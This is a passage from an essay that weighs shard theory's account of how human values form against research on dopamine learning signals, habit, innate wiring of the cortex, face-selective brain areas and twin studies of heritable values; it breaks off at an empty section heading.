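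The stimulation may have made the sugar water taste better than the rats expected, which would have been a real surprise for them. To check this, the researchers stimulated dopamine neurons while rats drank one of two equally liked flavours, but the rats' preference did not change. In another experiment, they replaced the expected sugar water with plain water. Most rats soon lost interest, but those that received stimulation with the water kept going to the port. The next day, without stimulation, they were still quicker to go there than the other rats.

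These experiments could easily have refuted the claim that dopamine drives learning, for example if the rats had ignored the visual cue. They show that a burst of dopamine is enough to make a rat learn about a cue for sugar, but not whether learning can happen without such a burst or what exactly the rat learns.

A rat might come to value a cue in itself, or it might learn which event follows the cue. *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* (2020) describes three experiments that favour the second possibility. Researchers activated dopamine neurons while rats learned how events were related, sometimes with no reward involved. The rats associated the cues with whatever came next, even another worthless cue, and the cues did not gain value of their own. Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction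 across different informational domains*, similarly found that dopamine release followed errors in predicting both neutral cues and reward.

Dudhabhate and Costa count such findings among the strongest challenges to the standard account, and expect researchers either to improve it greatly or to abandon it. Maes, Sharpe and colleagues (2020) defend the account in *Causal evidence supporting the proposal that dopamine transients function as temporal difference prediction errors*. They argue that the dopamine bursts evoked by reward-predicting cues also function as errors, as the account requires. Geoffrey Schoenbaum is an author of both this paper and the 2025 experiment on neutral cues, so the two sides are not really rival camps. Both sets of findings would fit a dopamine signal that carries errors about many things, including reward.

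A burst of dopamine is therefore weaker evidence of value learning than it once seemed. It may show only that the animal is improving its model of the world. Pope and Turner's theory requires that too, but it also requires reward to affect what the animal later pursues.

### Do animals learn backwards from rewards?

Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022) proposed a more radical alternative in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*. In their model, a reward makes the animal look back for events that might have caused it, and dopamine conveys how strongly an event seems to be causally linked to reward. In the standard account, the animal instead learns how much reward to expect after a cue. Suppose a school bell rings ten times a day and lunch follows only one of the rings. Their model starts from the probability that a bell came before lunch, which is 1, rather than the probability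 that lunch follows a bell, which is 0.1.

They compared the two accounts in eight tests. According to an editor's summary of the article, the results of every test, in every animal, challenged the standard account and were consistent with theirs.

*Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* (2026) reports that, across many conditions, the amount mice learned from each reward was proportional to the time between rewards. Widely spaced rewards therefore taught them as much per hour as frequent ones. This challenges standard models, which assume that an animal learns more in an hour if the hour contains more pairings of cue and reward.

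An invented example shows the size of the discrepancy. Suppose one mouse gets 60 rewards of size 1 in an hour and another gets 6, and both have a learning rate of 0.02. The stored value of the cue reaches about 0.70 in the first mouse and 0.11 in the second. If the second mouse instead learns ten times as fast from each reward, because its rewards are ten times as far apart, its stored value reaches about 0.74, close to the first mouse's.

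But the calculation still uses the old update rule, with a learning rate that depends on spacing. The finding refutes models that fix the learning rate in advance. The researchers concede that modified prediction-error models might fit their data.

There is also evidence for forward-looking prediction. After animals had learned to associate a cue with reward, Qian and colleagues weakened the association by giving extra rewards at other times. The extra rewards weakened it more when they came unannounced than when they followed a different cue. Forward-looking learning predicts this difference, because unannounced rewards teach the animal to expect reward whether or not the original cue appears. Backward-looking learning seems to predict no difference, since the original cue preceded neither kind of extra reward.

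*Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* (2026) calls that interpretation premature because animals may treat two cues for the same reward as partly the same cue. Every reward that follows either cue would then strengthen the shared association and protect the original cue. This reply is reasonable, but it adds an assumption to explain an awkward result, so the assumption needs its own test. If it is right, the protection should shrink when the two cues are very easy to tell apart.

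Either outcome of this dispute would give little support to the view that people do not learn values from reward. On both accounts, rewards determine which earlier events become important to the animal, though the accounts differ on the calculation.

### Learning what to do without learning what it is worth

Reward could also change behaviour without giving anything a stored value. Engineers distinguish value learning, in which a system estimates how much reward to expect, from policy learning, in which reward directly makes some actions more likely. Coddington, Lindo and Dudman (2023), in *Mesolimbic dopamine adapts the rate of learning from action*, found signs of policy learning in mice that were learning that a cue predicted a delayed reward. The strength of a mouse's first dopamine responses to reward correlated with how its learned behaviour developed, but not with how a value for the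 cue appeared to develop. Artificially changing dopamine also had several effects that value learning could not explain.

This is a problem for theorists who think the brain has to store values, but hardly for shard theory. Pope and Turner define values as influences on decisions, and a learned tendency to act a certain way influences decisions even if no neuron represents how good the result will be.

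Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, found a dopamine signal that looks less like reinforcement. They trained mice to go left or right depending on whether a burst of tones was mostly low or mostly high. In the tail of the striatum, dopamine on one side of the brain rose when the mouse moved towards the other side, and hardly responded to reward. The response to movement shrank as the mouse got used to making that movement after that sound, and grew again when they replaced the sound with white noise. They concluded that the signal is an action prediction error, which measures how unexpected an action is in a given situation, regardless of its result.

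The signal also affected learning. When the researchers triggered dopamine release there at the moment of choice, the mice gradually came to favour that choice. Triggering it when the outcome arrived had no significant effect. So the mice seem to have a mechanism that strengthens an action simply because they performed it.

Greenstreet and colleagues' own simulations suggest that such a mechanism could not replace reinforcement. A simulated mouse with only action prediction errors never learned the task, because it started by choosing at random and then repeated its random choices. One with only reward prediction errors learned it, and one with both learned faster. In real mice, silencing neurons in the tail of the striatum made no significant difference early in training, but the effects began to increase consistently once the mice were choosing correctly more than about 65% of the time.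 Reward apparently gets a useful behaviour started, and repetition then makes it stable.

### Working memory and habit in people

Anne Collins, a psychologist at Berkeley, has challenged the claim that people's choices rest on values learned from reward. In *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account of human reward-based learning* (2025), Collins analysed seven datasets with 594 participants, including children, older adults and people with schizophrenia. The participants saw one picture at a time, pressed one of three keys and learned whether the key was correct. Each block used two to six pictures, each shown 10 to 15 times.

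People can easily keep two pictures in working memory, which holds a little information for a short time. Six are too many, so they must also rely on a slower process. Researchers, including Collins in her earlier work, had assumed this process was reinforcement learning.

She tested the assumption by looking at people's mistakes. Every picture had two wrong keys. Suppose someone has wrongly pressed the left key three times for a picture and the middle key once. A reinforcement learner should have a lower value for the left key, so if it makes another mistake, it should tend to press the middle one. People did avoid their earlier mistakes in blocks with few pictures. In blocks of six pictures, this tendency disappeared in four of the five datasets that included them. In two datasets, people late in large blocks even tended to repeat the errors they had made more often before.

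Collins then fitted models in which each choice combines working memory with a slow process, and varied the slow process. A reinforcement process lowers the value of a key after an error. Her habit process treats an error like a success and strengthens whatever key the person pressed. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a starting strength of 0.33, two presses of a wrong key would take its strength down to 0.27 under reinforcement and up to 0.46 under habit. (Her best model also has a parameter that can make errors count for less, which I leave out of the arithmetic here.)

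The model combining working memory and habit fitted best in all six datasets where the feedback was always accurate. It also fitted best in the seventh, where the correct key brought positive feedback only 92% or 77% of the time. The comparison used a standard measure that penalizes models for extra adjustable parameters.

In simulations, a habit process that ignores the outcomes of choices performed at chance by itself. But when working memory steered enough of the choices, the simulated learner chose the better option more often, and the habit process strengthened that choice because it was repeated. The resulting behavior looked very much like reinforcement learning. In a task with only two options, it is therefore hard to tell reinforcement learning from a combination of working memory and habit, and the results of many experiments that seemed to support reinforcement learning in people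 are about equally likely under either explanation.

Collins raises several objections to her own conclusion. A model with all three processes fitted less well but could still reproduce the pattern of mistakes, so she can't rule out that reinforcement learning was also at work. Reinforcement learning might contribute more in other tasks, and a version she did not try might explain the mistakes. Her model also has to be reconciled with the extensive evidence of prediction errors in the striatum.

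Results from other tasks are mixed. *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?* (2019), a reply to earlier critics, presents evidence that people do use model-free reinforcement learning in a task with two-step trials. *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning* (2026) is closer to Collins's view. It covers a task where people chose repeatedly among four options. In the best account of their choices, the latest reward replaced the old value of the option they had just chosen, as in working memory, but the values of the other options changed gradually in response to rewards.

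Even if Collins is completely right about her tasks, reward still matters in them, because working memory uses the feedback to guide choices. But she found no evidence of a slow, lasting record of how good each action has been. That is a more serious problem for Cushman than for shard theory. He attributes people's reluctance to push a man in front of a trolley to the bad results of pushing people in the past. If moral habits worked like Collins's key presses, people would be reluctant because they have rarely pushed anyone. The two explanations make different predictions about a child who often pushed others and always got into trouble for it. However, key presses are very different from moral behavior, and her experiments don't show that the same process produces both.

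### The salt experiment

Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, found a case where animals act against what they have learned from reward. They put a metal lever into each rat's cage while playing a sound, then ran a solution about three times as salty as seawater into the rat's mouth through a tube. The rats found it disgusting. A different lever came before sugar water, and a third predicted nothing. The rats soon learned to turn away from the salt lever, and some pressed themselves against the opposite wall.

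After at least 50 such pairings, the researchers injected the rats with drugs that mimic a severe lack of sodium, a state the rats had never been in before. When the salt lever first reappeared the next day, without any solution, the rats approached, sniffed and nibbled it. Their behaviour towards the other two levers did not change, so the drugs had not simply made them more interested in levers in general.

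A learner that relies only on stored values could not do this. If each dose of salt has a reward of −1, then after 50 pairings the stored value of the lever is almost −1. The rats had not tasted salt since the injection, so they could not have learned that it was now pleasant. The lever's stored value would not have changed, and they should have kept away from it.

The behaviour makes sense if the rats had learned what the lever predicted, and their brains evaluated the prediction afresh:

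value of the lever = probability of salt after the lever × reward of salt in the current bodily state

The probability is learned and stays close to 1. The reward function is innate and gives salt, say, −1 in a healthy rat and +1 in one that lacks sodium, so the lever's value changes from −1 to +1 as soon as the rat becomes short of sodium. When the researchers let the rats recover their sodium, the lever lost much of its attraction again, although the rats had not tasted the strong solution since the day of the test.

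Ordinary model-based learning does not explain the result either, if the model contains only values the animal has experienced. Robinson and Berridge emphasize this, and note that in some earlier experiments rats in the new state did not work for salt until they had tasted it. The immediate change may therefore apply more to cues than to actions an animal chooses by remembering their results. Zhang, Berridge and colleagues had already proposed, in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (2009), that the current bodily state adjusts a cue's learned value at the moment the animal encounters the cue.

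Dopamine neurons themselves respond to salt this way. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* (2019) reports that their activity fell below baseline when healthy rats tasted salt but rose when sodium-depleted rats tasted it, even more than it had for sugar. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* (2023) models such responses by adding a measure of bodily need to an otherwise ordinary reinforcement learner. This addition can be tested beyond salt, because it implies that other bodily needs should also change the value of cues immediately, which may be false for some of them.

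An evolutionary psychologist can also cite the salt experiment as support. Sodium deficiency is a recurrent danger for wild animals, and an appetite that appears fully formed the first time it is needed is close to a textbook case of an evolved module. The rats learned the connection between salt and the lever. Byrnes would describe the same appetite as part of an innate reward function, and the rats' behaviour fits both descriptions equally well.

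### Which versions survive?

The salt experiment refutes the simplest version of the reinforcement assumption, in which an animal wants things only to the extent that they have been rewarding in the past. The diversity of dopamine neurons rules out another simple version, in which they all broadcast the same reward prediction error. There is also evidence against models with a fixed learning rate. Collins has made it much harder to infer from simple choice tasks that people store the values of their actions.

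A more complicated version remains plausible. In it, an innate reward function depends on the state of the body, the brain learns what leads to what, and reward affects which actions an animal tries and repeats. Some of those actions persist as habits after the reward has stopped mattering. Byrnes's theory already has most of these parts. They can be added to shard theory, but it would then need an account of how much of what people want depends on innate responses to their current state, and how much on their reinforcement history.

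A test that predicts people's values from their history also has to specify what that history records. If repetition strengthens values regardless of the result, a list of what a person has been rewarded for will predict their values less well than a list of everything they have regularly done. Reinforcement would be seriously challenged as a theory of values if adding the record of rewards to the record of actions did not improve the predictions. In the simulations by Greenstreet and colleagues, the learner with no reward signal never learned the task, so reward did contribute something beyond repetition.

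## Could it be shown that the cortex is not learned from scratch?

Even if the brain learns from reward, genes might have built many values into the cortex before it receives any reward. Pope and Turner rule this out by assuming that the cortex learns from scratch. Their assumption concerns only the connections between neighbouring neurons, so genes may still determine the cortex's large-scale layout, including which areas connect to which.

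Byrnes defines the idea more exactly in *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* (revised 2026). Part of the brain learns from scratch if its early signals help the animal no more often than chance and become useful only as it learns. He compares this to the ability to remember, which is very useful, but not on the first day of life, when there is nothing to remember yet.

A lot can still be innate under this definition, such as the learning rules, the wiring between areas, and the ages at which each area learns fastest. Byrnes writes that the cortex could even have 50,000 different learning algorithms in 50,000 places, although he doubts that it does. So the evidence Miller cited that the structure of the cortex is heritable didn't contradict the assumption. Evidence against it would have to show that the local wiring does something useful before any learning.

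Not every change with experience counts as learning from scratch. A circuit in the mouse hypothalamus makes a mouse more aggressive if it keeps winning fights. This requires little more than a counter. The sibling detector that Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides propose could work similarly, with an innate rule and one adjustable estimate for each sibling. It would be compatible with Byrnes's hypothesis if it were in the hypothalamus or brainstem, but not if it were in the cortex.

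Byrnes thinks that local wiring is random partly because the genome holds so little information. It has about 3 billion base pairs, and each can take four forms, which is two bits, so the whole genome holds about 6 billion bits. The adult cerebellum has about 50 billion granule cells, tiny neurons that mix incoming signals. Even if the genome did nothing but specify these cells, it would have only 0.12 bits for each, less than the one bit needed for a single yes-or-no choice.

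Genes cannot specify each granule cell's connections individually. They could still produce a regular pattern, because a short rule can generate a very large structure. But Byrnes points out that genetically identical fruit flies differ in how their signal-mixing cells connect. If the mixing is random, any neurons that receive the mixed signals have to learn what to do with them. Many areas of the human cortex also have granule cells, but a fly's brain is weak evidence about the human cortex.

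Recent whole-brain cell atlases fit Byrnes's picture, showing the greatest variety of neuron types in deep structures such as the hypothalamus and brainstem, even though the cortex and cerebellum have far more neurons. One would expect this if genes built many specialised circuits in the deep structures and large numbers of similar learning units elsewhere. But a list of cell types doesn't show how neighbouring cells connect, so the atlases don't settle whether local wiring or large-scale layout is learned.

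### Can genes make people afraid of death?

*Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* (Turner, 2022) argues that genes cannot directly create a fear of death. To do so, they would have to build a circuit that becomes active when a person thinks about death and connect it to whatever produces fear. But children have to learn the concept of death, and genes cannot set up in advance a connection to a circuit whose location depends on learning. Turner got the idea from artificial neural networks. An engineer who wants a network to value trees probably can't write code before training that will find the network's concept of a tree.

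Byrnes illustrates the problem with invented numbers. Suppose genes connected neurons 89,642 and 976,387 in the temporal lobe to the circuits for fear. This would make everyone afraid of death only if those neurons represented death in everyone. Byrnes accepts that most people may represent death in the same part of the temporal lobe, perhaps even to within a millimetre, but he thinks it very unlikely that they use the same neurons. People understand death in different ways, and small children may not know about it at all.

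Turner applies the same reasoning to thoughts about gaining power, being scammed, cheating on a partner, one's own family and other people's status. He makes an exception for anything a circuit can detect directly from the senses. The cells that carry signals out of the eye are in a predictable place, so he doesn't object to the idea of an innate circuit that uses those signals to detect cute faces and trigger reward.

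Miller objected that genes never need to locate anything in the brain. Genetic variants produce slightly different bodies, and the variants that work better spread. Genes produce spines, hearts and retinas without scanning a finished one, and Miller thought Turner's argument, taken literally, would imply that they can't. Pope replied that the argument is about mechanism. He accepts that genes influence values, but thinks the difficulty of connecting an innate circuit to a learned concept limits how they can do it, much as chemistry limits how a cell can work.

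The comparison with a spine fails if concepts are learned from scratch. A spine grows where chemical signals direct it, and these are much the same in every embryo, whereas the location of a learned concept depends on the person's childhood. Natural selection can favour a connection between death and fear only if development can make that connection in one child after another. But Miller denies that the cortex learns from scratch, so for him a concept may be more like a spine. Turner's argument cannot settle that disagreement, because it starts from the assumption that the cortex does learn from scratch.

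Even if the assumption is true, genes could reach a learned concept indirectly. A newly hatched chick becomes attached to a large moving thing that stays nearby, normally its mother. In a comment on Turner's article, one reader suggested that a crude innate detector picks out the mother while the chick learns what she looks like, after which the chick follows only her. Genes don't have to specify in advance which neurons will represent her, because those neurons can be picked out by their being active at the same time as the detector. As one would expect if the detector is crude, a chick can also become attached to a human or a glider.

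Turner accepted this account of chicks but didn't think it affected his argument, since the senses can detect a large moving object. He asked what the cue could be for an abstract concept such as being cheated. It would have to accompany the concept reliably enough to explain why people care so much about punishing cheats. Another critic suggested that many of the cues come from inside the body. Thinking about a dangerous-looking person with a weapon activates older circuits that prepare the body to fight or flee. The cortex learns to predict these changes, which links its concept of danger to them. Turner agreed that he should have discussed the older circuits, but he knew of no evidence that they give genes access to abstract concepts.

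Turner's argument is therefore convincing against a direct innate connection between the concept of death and fear. It doesn't rule out an innate cue that leads every child to learn that fear, and Pope himself expects genes to guide values indirectly. To settle the dispute, researchers would then have to look for cues one value at a time. They can test a proposed cue in cases where it occurs without the concept. For example, if certain sounds and movements teach children to fear death, they should also frighten children who know the sounds and movements are harmless.

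Turner first gave less than a 4% chance that evolution had produced a circuit that detects thoughts about other people. After a conversation with another researcher, he gave about an 8% chance that genes have access to several such mental events, then lowered it to 3%. He lowered it partly because of a 1950s argument by the biologist Daniel Lehrman, who objected to calling a chick's pecking innate because the movements develop gradually inside the egg. But chicks reliably end up pecking, so the example hardly shows that genes have little control over the result, even though Lehrman was right that the word "innate" doesn't explain how pecking develops.

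### Monkeys that had never seen a face

Studying how the brain responds to faces is a good way to test for innate wiring in the cortex. Faces matter to every infant monkey and human, and adults of both have small cortical areas that respond more to faces than to other objects, in much the same places across individuals. If these areas developed in a monkey that had never seen a face, their local wiring would probably be innate.

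Byrnes asks three questions about any impressive behaviour in an infant. First, is it real? Researchers have argued for decades about whether newborns imitate an adult who sticks out his tongue, since newborns also stick out their tongues in response to flashing lights and bursts of music. Second, could the infant have learned it? A three-month-old baby has been awake for about 4 million seconds, and learning may begin in the womb. Third, does the behaviour come from the cortex or from the brainstem, which has its own visual circuits?

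Sugita (2008), in *Face perception in monkeys reared with no exposure to faces*, kept infant monkeys from seeing any face for 6 to 24 months. When he tested them with photographs, they preferred human and monkey faces and could tell individual faces of both kinds apart. He then let each monkey see either human or monkey faces for a month. The monkeys soon became selective for faces of the species they had seen, and had great difficulty regaining the ability to distinguish faces of the other species. The review *Face processing in animal models* presents this as evidence for an innate representation of faces that exposure then refines. It adds that studies of three-week-old rhesus macaques raised without faces support an early, coarse representation.

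*Seeing faces is necessary for face-patch formation* (Arcaro, Schade and colleagues, 2017) examined the cortex itself. Staff wearing welders' masks raised three macaques by hand. They played with the monkeys several times a day and gave them toys and furry surrogates that moved when the monkeys did. The macaques could hear and smell other monkeys behind a curtain. The researchers later scanned the brains of these three macaques and four normally raised ones while they looked at pictures of faces, hands and objects.

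By 200 days of age, all the normal monkeys had stable face patches, areas that respond more to faces than to objects. The face-deprived monkeys had weak and inconsistent responses of this kind, or none. They did have areas that responded more to hands, and these were larger than in the normal monkeys, averaging 311 cubic millimetres of the region examined compared with 202. Their areas for bodies and scenes were in roughly the usual places. The map of the visual field across the visual cortex was also normal. Arcaro and colleagues had previously found this map in newborn macaques.

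They use the map to explain why face patches normally develop in the same places in every monkey. Part of the cortex receives signals mainly from the centre of the gaze. Young monkeys look straight at faces, so faces repeatedly activate that part, and learning strengthens the connections that respond to them. Scenes fill the whole visual field, and areas for scenes develop where the map represents the edges of that field. In this account, the map is innate and each area's preference for faces or scenes is learned. The experiment supports learned local wiring and counts against a learned large-scale layout. Pope and Turner don't assume that the large-scale layout is learned.

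A defender of innate face patches could reply that the deprived monkeys were born with them, but that the patches withered because the monkeys saw no faces. Arcaro and colleagues answer that nobody has found face patches at birth, and that an innate preference so dependent on experience is very hard to distinguish from a learned one. At one month, normally raised macaques already respond more to faces than to scenes, but they respond just as strongly to objects as to faces. The researchers first showed the deprived monkeys faces in the scanner at 151 days or later. Repeating the experiment in the first weeks of life, before the patches had much time to wither, could test the withering hypothesis.

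The damage may be permanent. *A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology*, a later review from the same research group, reports that the deprived monkeys' face areas never became as strong as normal ones, even after the monkeys had seen faces. The cortex may learn about faces easily only at an early age, or the monkeys may have acquired different habits of looking. Neither explanation requires innate wiring for faces, since learning from scratch allows for innate periods of faster learning.

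### Do monkeys have to learn to look at faces?

Arcaro and colleagues also recorded which parts of photographs the monkeys looked at. In 19 pictures with prominent faces and hands, all four normal monkeys looked more at the faces, while all three deprived monkeys looked more at the hands. The researchers concluded that monkeys learn to look at faces because doing so brings them reward.

This result can be consistent with Sugita's, despite the apparent contradiction, because Sugita compared faces with ordinary objects and this experiment compared them with hands. A monkey that has received all its food and company from gloved hands could easily prefer hands to faces and still prefer faces to ordinary objects.

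Arcaro and colleagues also question Sugita's finding. His deprived monkeys looked more at faces than at objects on average, but the difference wasn't statistically significant, and neither was their ability to tell faces apart. Both results were significant in his normal monkeys. This weakens his conclusion, but it doesn't show that the deprived monkeys had no preference, because a small experiment can miss a real effect. Withering doesn't explain why the two experiments differ either. Sugita's monkeys apparently kept their preference for at least six months without faces, whereas Arcaro and colleagues began testing theirs at three months.

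Even if Sugita was right, his result wouldn't refute the assumption that the cortex is learned from scratch. A brainstem circuit that turns the eyes towards face-like patterns could produce the monkeys' preference for faces. The brainstem is less likely to explain how they told individual faces apart, but they may have learned to compare shapes in general from everything else they had seen. The result would count against learned local wiring or a learned large-scale layout only if someone showed that the cortex produced the behaviour without learning.

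### Infants and people born blind

Researchers can't raise human babies without letting them see faces, but they can scan them very young. Heather Kosakowski and colleagues reported in 2022 that infants between two and nine months old had areas that responded selectively to faces, bodies and scenes, in the same places as in adults. The infants also saw pictures of objects, so the researchers could check that the face area responded more to faces than to either objects or scenes. Arcaro and colleagues had dismissed earlier results from infants of five to six months because the areas responded equally to faces and objects.

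If learning produces these areas, the newer finding means it must work quickly. But even a two-month-old has spent more than 2 million seconds awake, often with a face close by, so the finding doesn't count against learned local wiring. The areas' consistent locations are some evidence that the large-scale layout isn't learned.

The explanation based on gaze is harder to apply to people born blind. Apurva Ratan Murty and colleagues reported in 2020 that when blind people felt 3D-printed faces in a scanner, they had face-selective responses in roughly the same area as sighted people. The blind participants had never looked at a face, so direction of gaze could not have determined the location. The researchers suggested that long-range connections determine it, which would make this part of the layout innate. The local wiring could still be learned, because blind people have had many chances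 to touch faces, including their own.

This also weakens one of Turner's replies. He considered whether genes could find a concept because it forms in the same relative place in everyone. He answered that people born blind develop very different functional brain areas, so a circuit that relied on the usual location of the concept of a person would fail in them, yet they still care about others. The scans suggest that the brain processes faces, at least, in roughly the same place with or without sight.

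Byrnes's point about individual neurons still holds, since even a cubic millimetre of cortex contains tens of thousands of them. But genes may not need to target individual neurons. If an area reliably comes to respond to faces, a broad innate connection from the whole area to a reward circuit could make faces rewarding, regardless of which neurons represent which face. The same mechanism would work for death only if an area reliably came to respond to death and little else.

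### An observation that would refute the assumption

The best evidence against learned local wiring would come from newborn monkeys kept in the dark until the experiment. Researchers could show them their first pictures while recording from the part of the cortex where face patches later develop. The assumption that this wiring is learned would be hard to defend if neurons there responded more to faces than to other images of the same size, curvature and contrast. To rule out the brainstem as the reason newborns turn towards faces, the researchers would also have to show that silencing these neurons stopped the turning.

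Darkness doesn't exclude all learning, because the eyes send spontaneous signals to the brain before birth and the cortex might learn from those. The researchers would therefore need a second group of monkeys in which they prevented this activity from changing connections in the cortex. If those monkeys had the same selective neurons and turned towards faces just as readily, the local wiring would have been useful before any learning, and the assumption would be false for that part of the cortex.

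Byrnes says that minor exceptions wouldn't surprise him, so one innate face area wouldn't refute his view of the cortex as a whole. Similar results in several areas, including some that aren't purely sensory, would refute it. There would then be neurons in predictable places that genes could connect to fear or reward, and Turner would lose his main reason for thinking that genes can't do this.

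## Does the heritability of values count against learning accounts?

Miller's main objection to shard theory was about differences between people, so it doesn't depend on how the cortex is wired. He argued that if people built their values from experience and a few innate rewards that everyone shares, genetic differences should be only weakly related to what adults value. Twin studies suggest that the relationship is fairly strong. These studies estimate heritability, the share of the differences between people in one population that is associated with genetic differences.

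### How the twin method works

Identical twins have the same DNA sequence, while fraternal twins share on average half of the DNA that varies between people. Twins of both kinds usually grow up together. If identical twins are more alike than fraternal twins in how much they value tradition, genes are a likely reason.

The geneticist Douglas Falconer's formulas put numbers on this. They treat the correlation between twins as the sum of a genetic part (h², the heritability) and a shared environment (c², anything else that makes children of one family alike). Fraternal twins get only half of the genetic part. With invented but realistic correlations of 0.45 and 0.25:

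identical twins: h² + c² = 0.45

fraternal twins: ½h² + c² = 0.25

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves ½h² = 0.20, so the heritability is 0.40. The shared environment is 0.45 − 0.40 = 0.05. The remaining 0.55 is the non-shared environment, which covers whatever makes identical twins differ, including different friends, chance events in the womb and careless answers to the questionnaire.

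The formulas assume that identical twins don't have more similar environments than fraternal twins in ways that affect their values. People do treat identical twins more alike. Felson (2014) notes little evidence that this makes their outcomes more alike, so behaviour geneticists have generally thought it doesn't bias their estimates. But even a small effect would matter, because the formula doubles it. If similar treatment produced 0.05 of the identical twins' correlation, the true heritability would be 0.30 instead of 0.40.

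The method also assumes that parents don't choose each other for their values. When they do, fraternal twins share more than half of the relevant genetic differences. If they shared 60%, the gap of 0.20 between the correlations for the two kinds of twins would be 40% of the heritability, which would then be 0.50. The method can therefore give estimates that are too low as well as too high.

A heritability of 0.40 for love of tradition means that genetic differences account for 40% of the variation in it within one population at one time, not that 40% of any one person's love of tradition comes from their genes. It also doesn't show how the genes have their effect. A reader of Byrnes's *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL* pointed out that people whose genes make them small and weak have more reason to fear aggressive people and wild activities, so they would learn from experience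 to be more anxious. Anxiety would then be heritable even if everyone had the same innate rewards.

### What twin studies of values have found

Twito and Knafo-Noam reviewed all the published twin studies of values in *Beyond culture and the family* (2020) and sorted the results by Schwartz's scheme. For most values in most studies, identical twins were more alike than fraternal twins. The statistically significant heritabilities ranged from 24.5% to 85.7%, but this range makes values look somewhat more heritable than they are because it leaves out the estimates that were not significant. The shared environment generally had weaker effects, and the non-shared environment contributed to every value. In *Phenotypic, genetic and environmental properties of the Portrait Values Questionnaire*, a study of 690 Australian twins, all of Schwartz's ten values except achievement showed genetic effects,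 but these ranged only from 10.8% to 38%.

Data from twins alone cannot show how parents pass on their values. *Genetic and Environmental Parent–Child Transmission of Value Orientations* (Kandler, Gottschling and Spinath, 2016) therefore included parents too. In 399 German families with twins aged 7 to 11, the children and most of the parents read short descriptions of people, such as someone who likes to take risks, and rated how similar they were to them. Averaged over eight values, genes accounted for 26% of the differences between the children, or 37% after a correction for the questionnaire's unreliability. What parents passed on through upbringing accounted for about 1%. Experiences that twins shared for other reasons, perhaps through their friends, accounted for 7%, and most of the rest was specific to each twin. Heritability ranged from zero for security to 40% for benevolence and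 47% for achievement.

Falconer's formulas give an impossible result for benevolence, a negative estimate for shared environment. After adjustment for age and sex, the correlation was 0.45 for identical twins and 0.12 for same-sex fraternal twins, which gives a heritability of 0.66 and a shared environment of −0.21. Some genetic variants may affect benevolence only in combination, and fraternal twins often inherit different combinations. Kandler and colleagues used a model that allows for this. With only 132 same-sex fraternal pairs, chance may also have contributed to the impossible estimate.

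Parents can influence their children's values in ways that the 1% for upbringing doesn't include. Two children may react differently to the same strict father, and the model counts the difference as non-shared environment. Parents also provide surroundings that fit their own genetic leanings, for example when traditional parents choose to live among other traditional people. The model counts this overlap between genes and upbringing separately. It was largest for power, at 5%.

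Results for moral concerns are less consistent. Smith and colleagues (2017) found no consistent genetic influence on them in Australian twins. Zakharin and Bates (2022) found that two broad groups of moral concerns were heritable in two twin studies totalling 2,020 participants. In *Basic value orientations and moral foundations*, Zapko-Willmes, Schwartz and colleagues (2021) studied 555 twin pairs and found a substantial genetic overlap between conservation values, such as conformity and security, and moral concerns that bind groups together.

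### Can the estimates be trusted?

*Twin heritability models can tell you whatever you want to hear* argues that culture can look just like genetics when parents pass it on to their children, so researchers may need data on families separated by adoption or fostering to tell the two apart. Results on schooling show that the choice of model can matter a lot. When researchers in Denmark added twins' spouses and children to the usual model and relaxed some of its assumptions, they attributed only 9% of the differences in years of schooling to genes and half to environments that some relatives share more than others do.

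Researchers can use DNA to check heritability estimates without comparing identical and fraternal twins. Each child gets a random half of each parent's DNA, so some pairs of siblings share slightly more than others without anyone in the family knowing. If the siblings who share more are also more alike, similar treatment is unlikely to be the reason. Alexander Young and colleagues used this randomness in a 2018 study of 54,888 Icelanders. They estimated the heritability of educational attainment at 17%, less than half the usual estimate from twin studies, although their standard error was 9 percentage points.

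These results don't show that the twin estimates for values are wrong, because schooling depends on money and local schools in ways that a liking for tradition may not. But they are a good reason not to rely on the exact numbers. Miller acknowledged in 2022 that there were no very good genome-wide studies of political, religious and moral values yet. Still, a heritability of zero for values in general is unlikely, because adoption studies and comparisons of other relatives also suggest genetic influences on behaviour.

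### Miller's case against shard theory

Miller took shard theory to mean that everyone has much the same few innate rewards and that differences in values come from family, culture and other experiences. He concluded that the theory predicts that adult values will show little heritability, and that heritability will fall from birth as experience accumulates.

He argued against the first prediction by citing a 2015 analysis of twin studies covering 17,804 traits, which found an average heritability of 49% and typically negligible effects of the shared family environment. He put the heritability of political values at about 40%, and listed food preferences, religiosity and vegetarianism among the heritable traits. He argued against the second prediction by citing evidence that the heritability of intelligence rises from about 20% in infancy to about 80% in adulthood. He thought shard theory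 could perhaps be revised to fit these findings, so he didn't claim to have refuted it.

Evidence that the heritability of values rises with age is weaker. Uzefovsky, Döring and Knafo-Noam (2015), in *Values in Middle Childhood*, knew of only one twin study that had followed people's values over time. In that study, the heritability of religious values rose from 29% in adolescence to 41% in young adulthood, while the effect of the shared environment fell from 44% to 37%.

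Uzefovsky and colleagues' own study had 174 pairs of seven-year-old Israeli twins sort 20 cartoons by how important the pictured activities were to them. Heritability was 47% for values concerned with power and achievement, 31% for conservation, 29% for concern for others and zero for openness to change. The slightly older German children did show genetic effects on the two main openness values, self-direction and stimulation. Uzefovsky and colleagues suggest that genes affect openness later because adults decide most of what a seven-year-old does. A curious child gets more freedom to explore as she grows up, and other people may respond by encouraging her curiosity.

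That is plausible, but the two studies used different questionnaires in different countries, and the Israeli one had only 62 identical pairs. Other comparisons can suggest the opposite trend. Achievement was the most heritable value among the German children but the only one with no genetic effect in the Australian study. The analysis of personality traits that Miller cited also found small decreases in heritability with age. A general rise in the heritability of values is possible, but researchers haven't yet established it.

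### Learning that continues and learning that gets stuck

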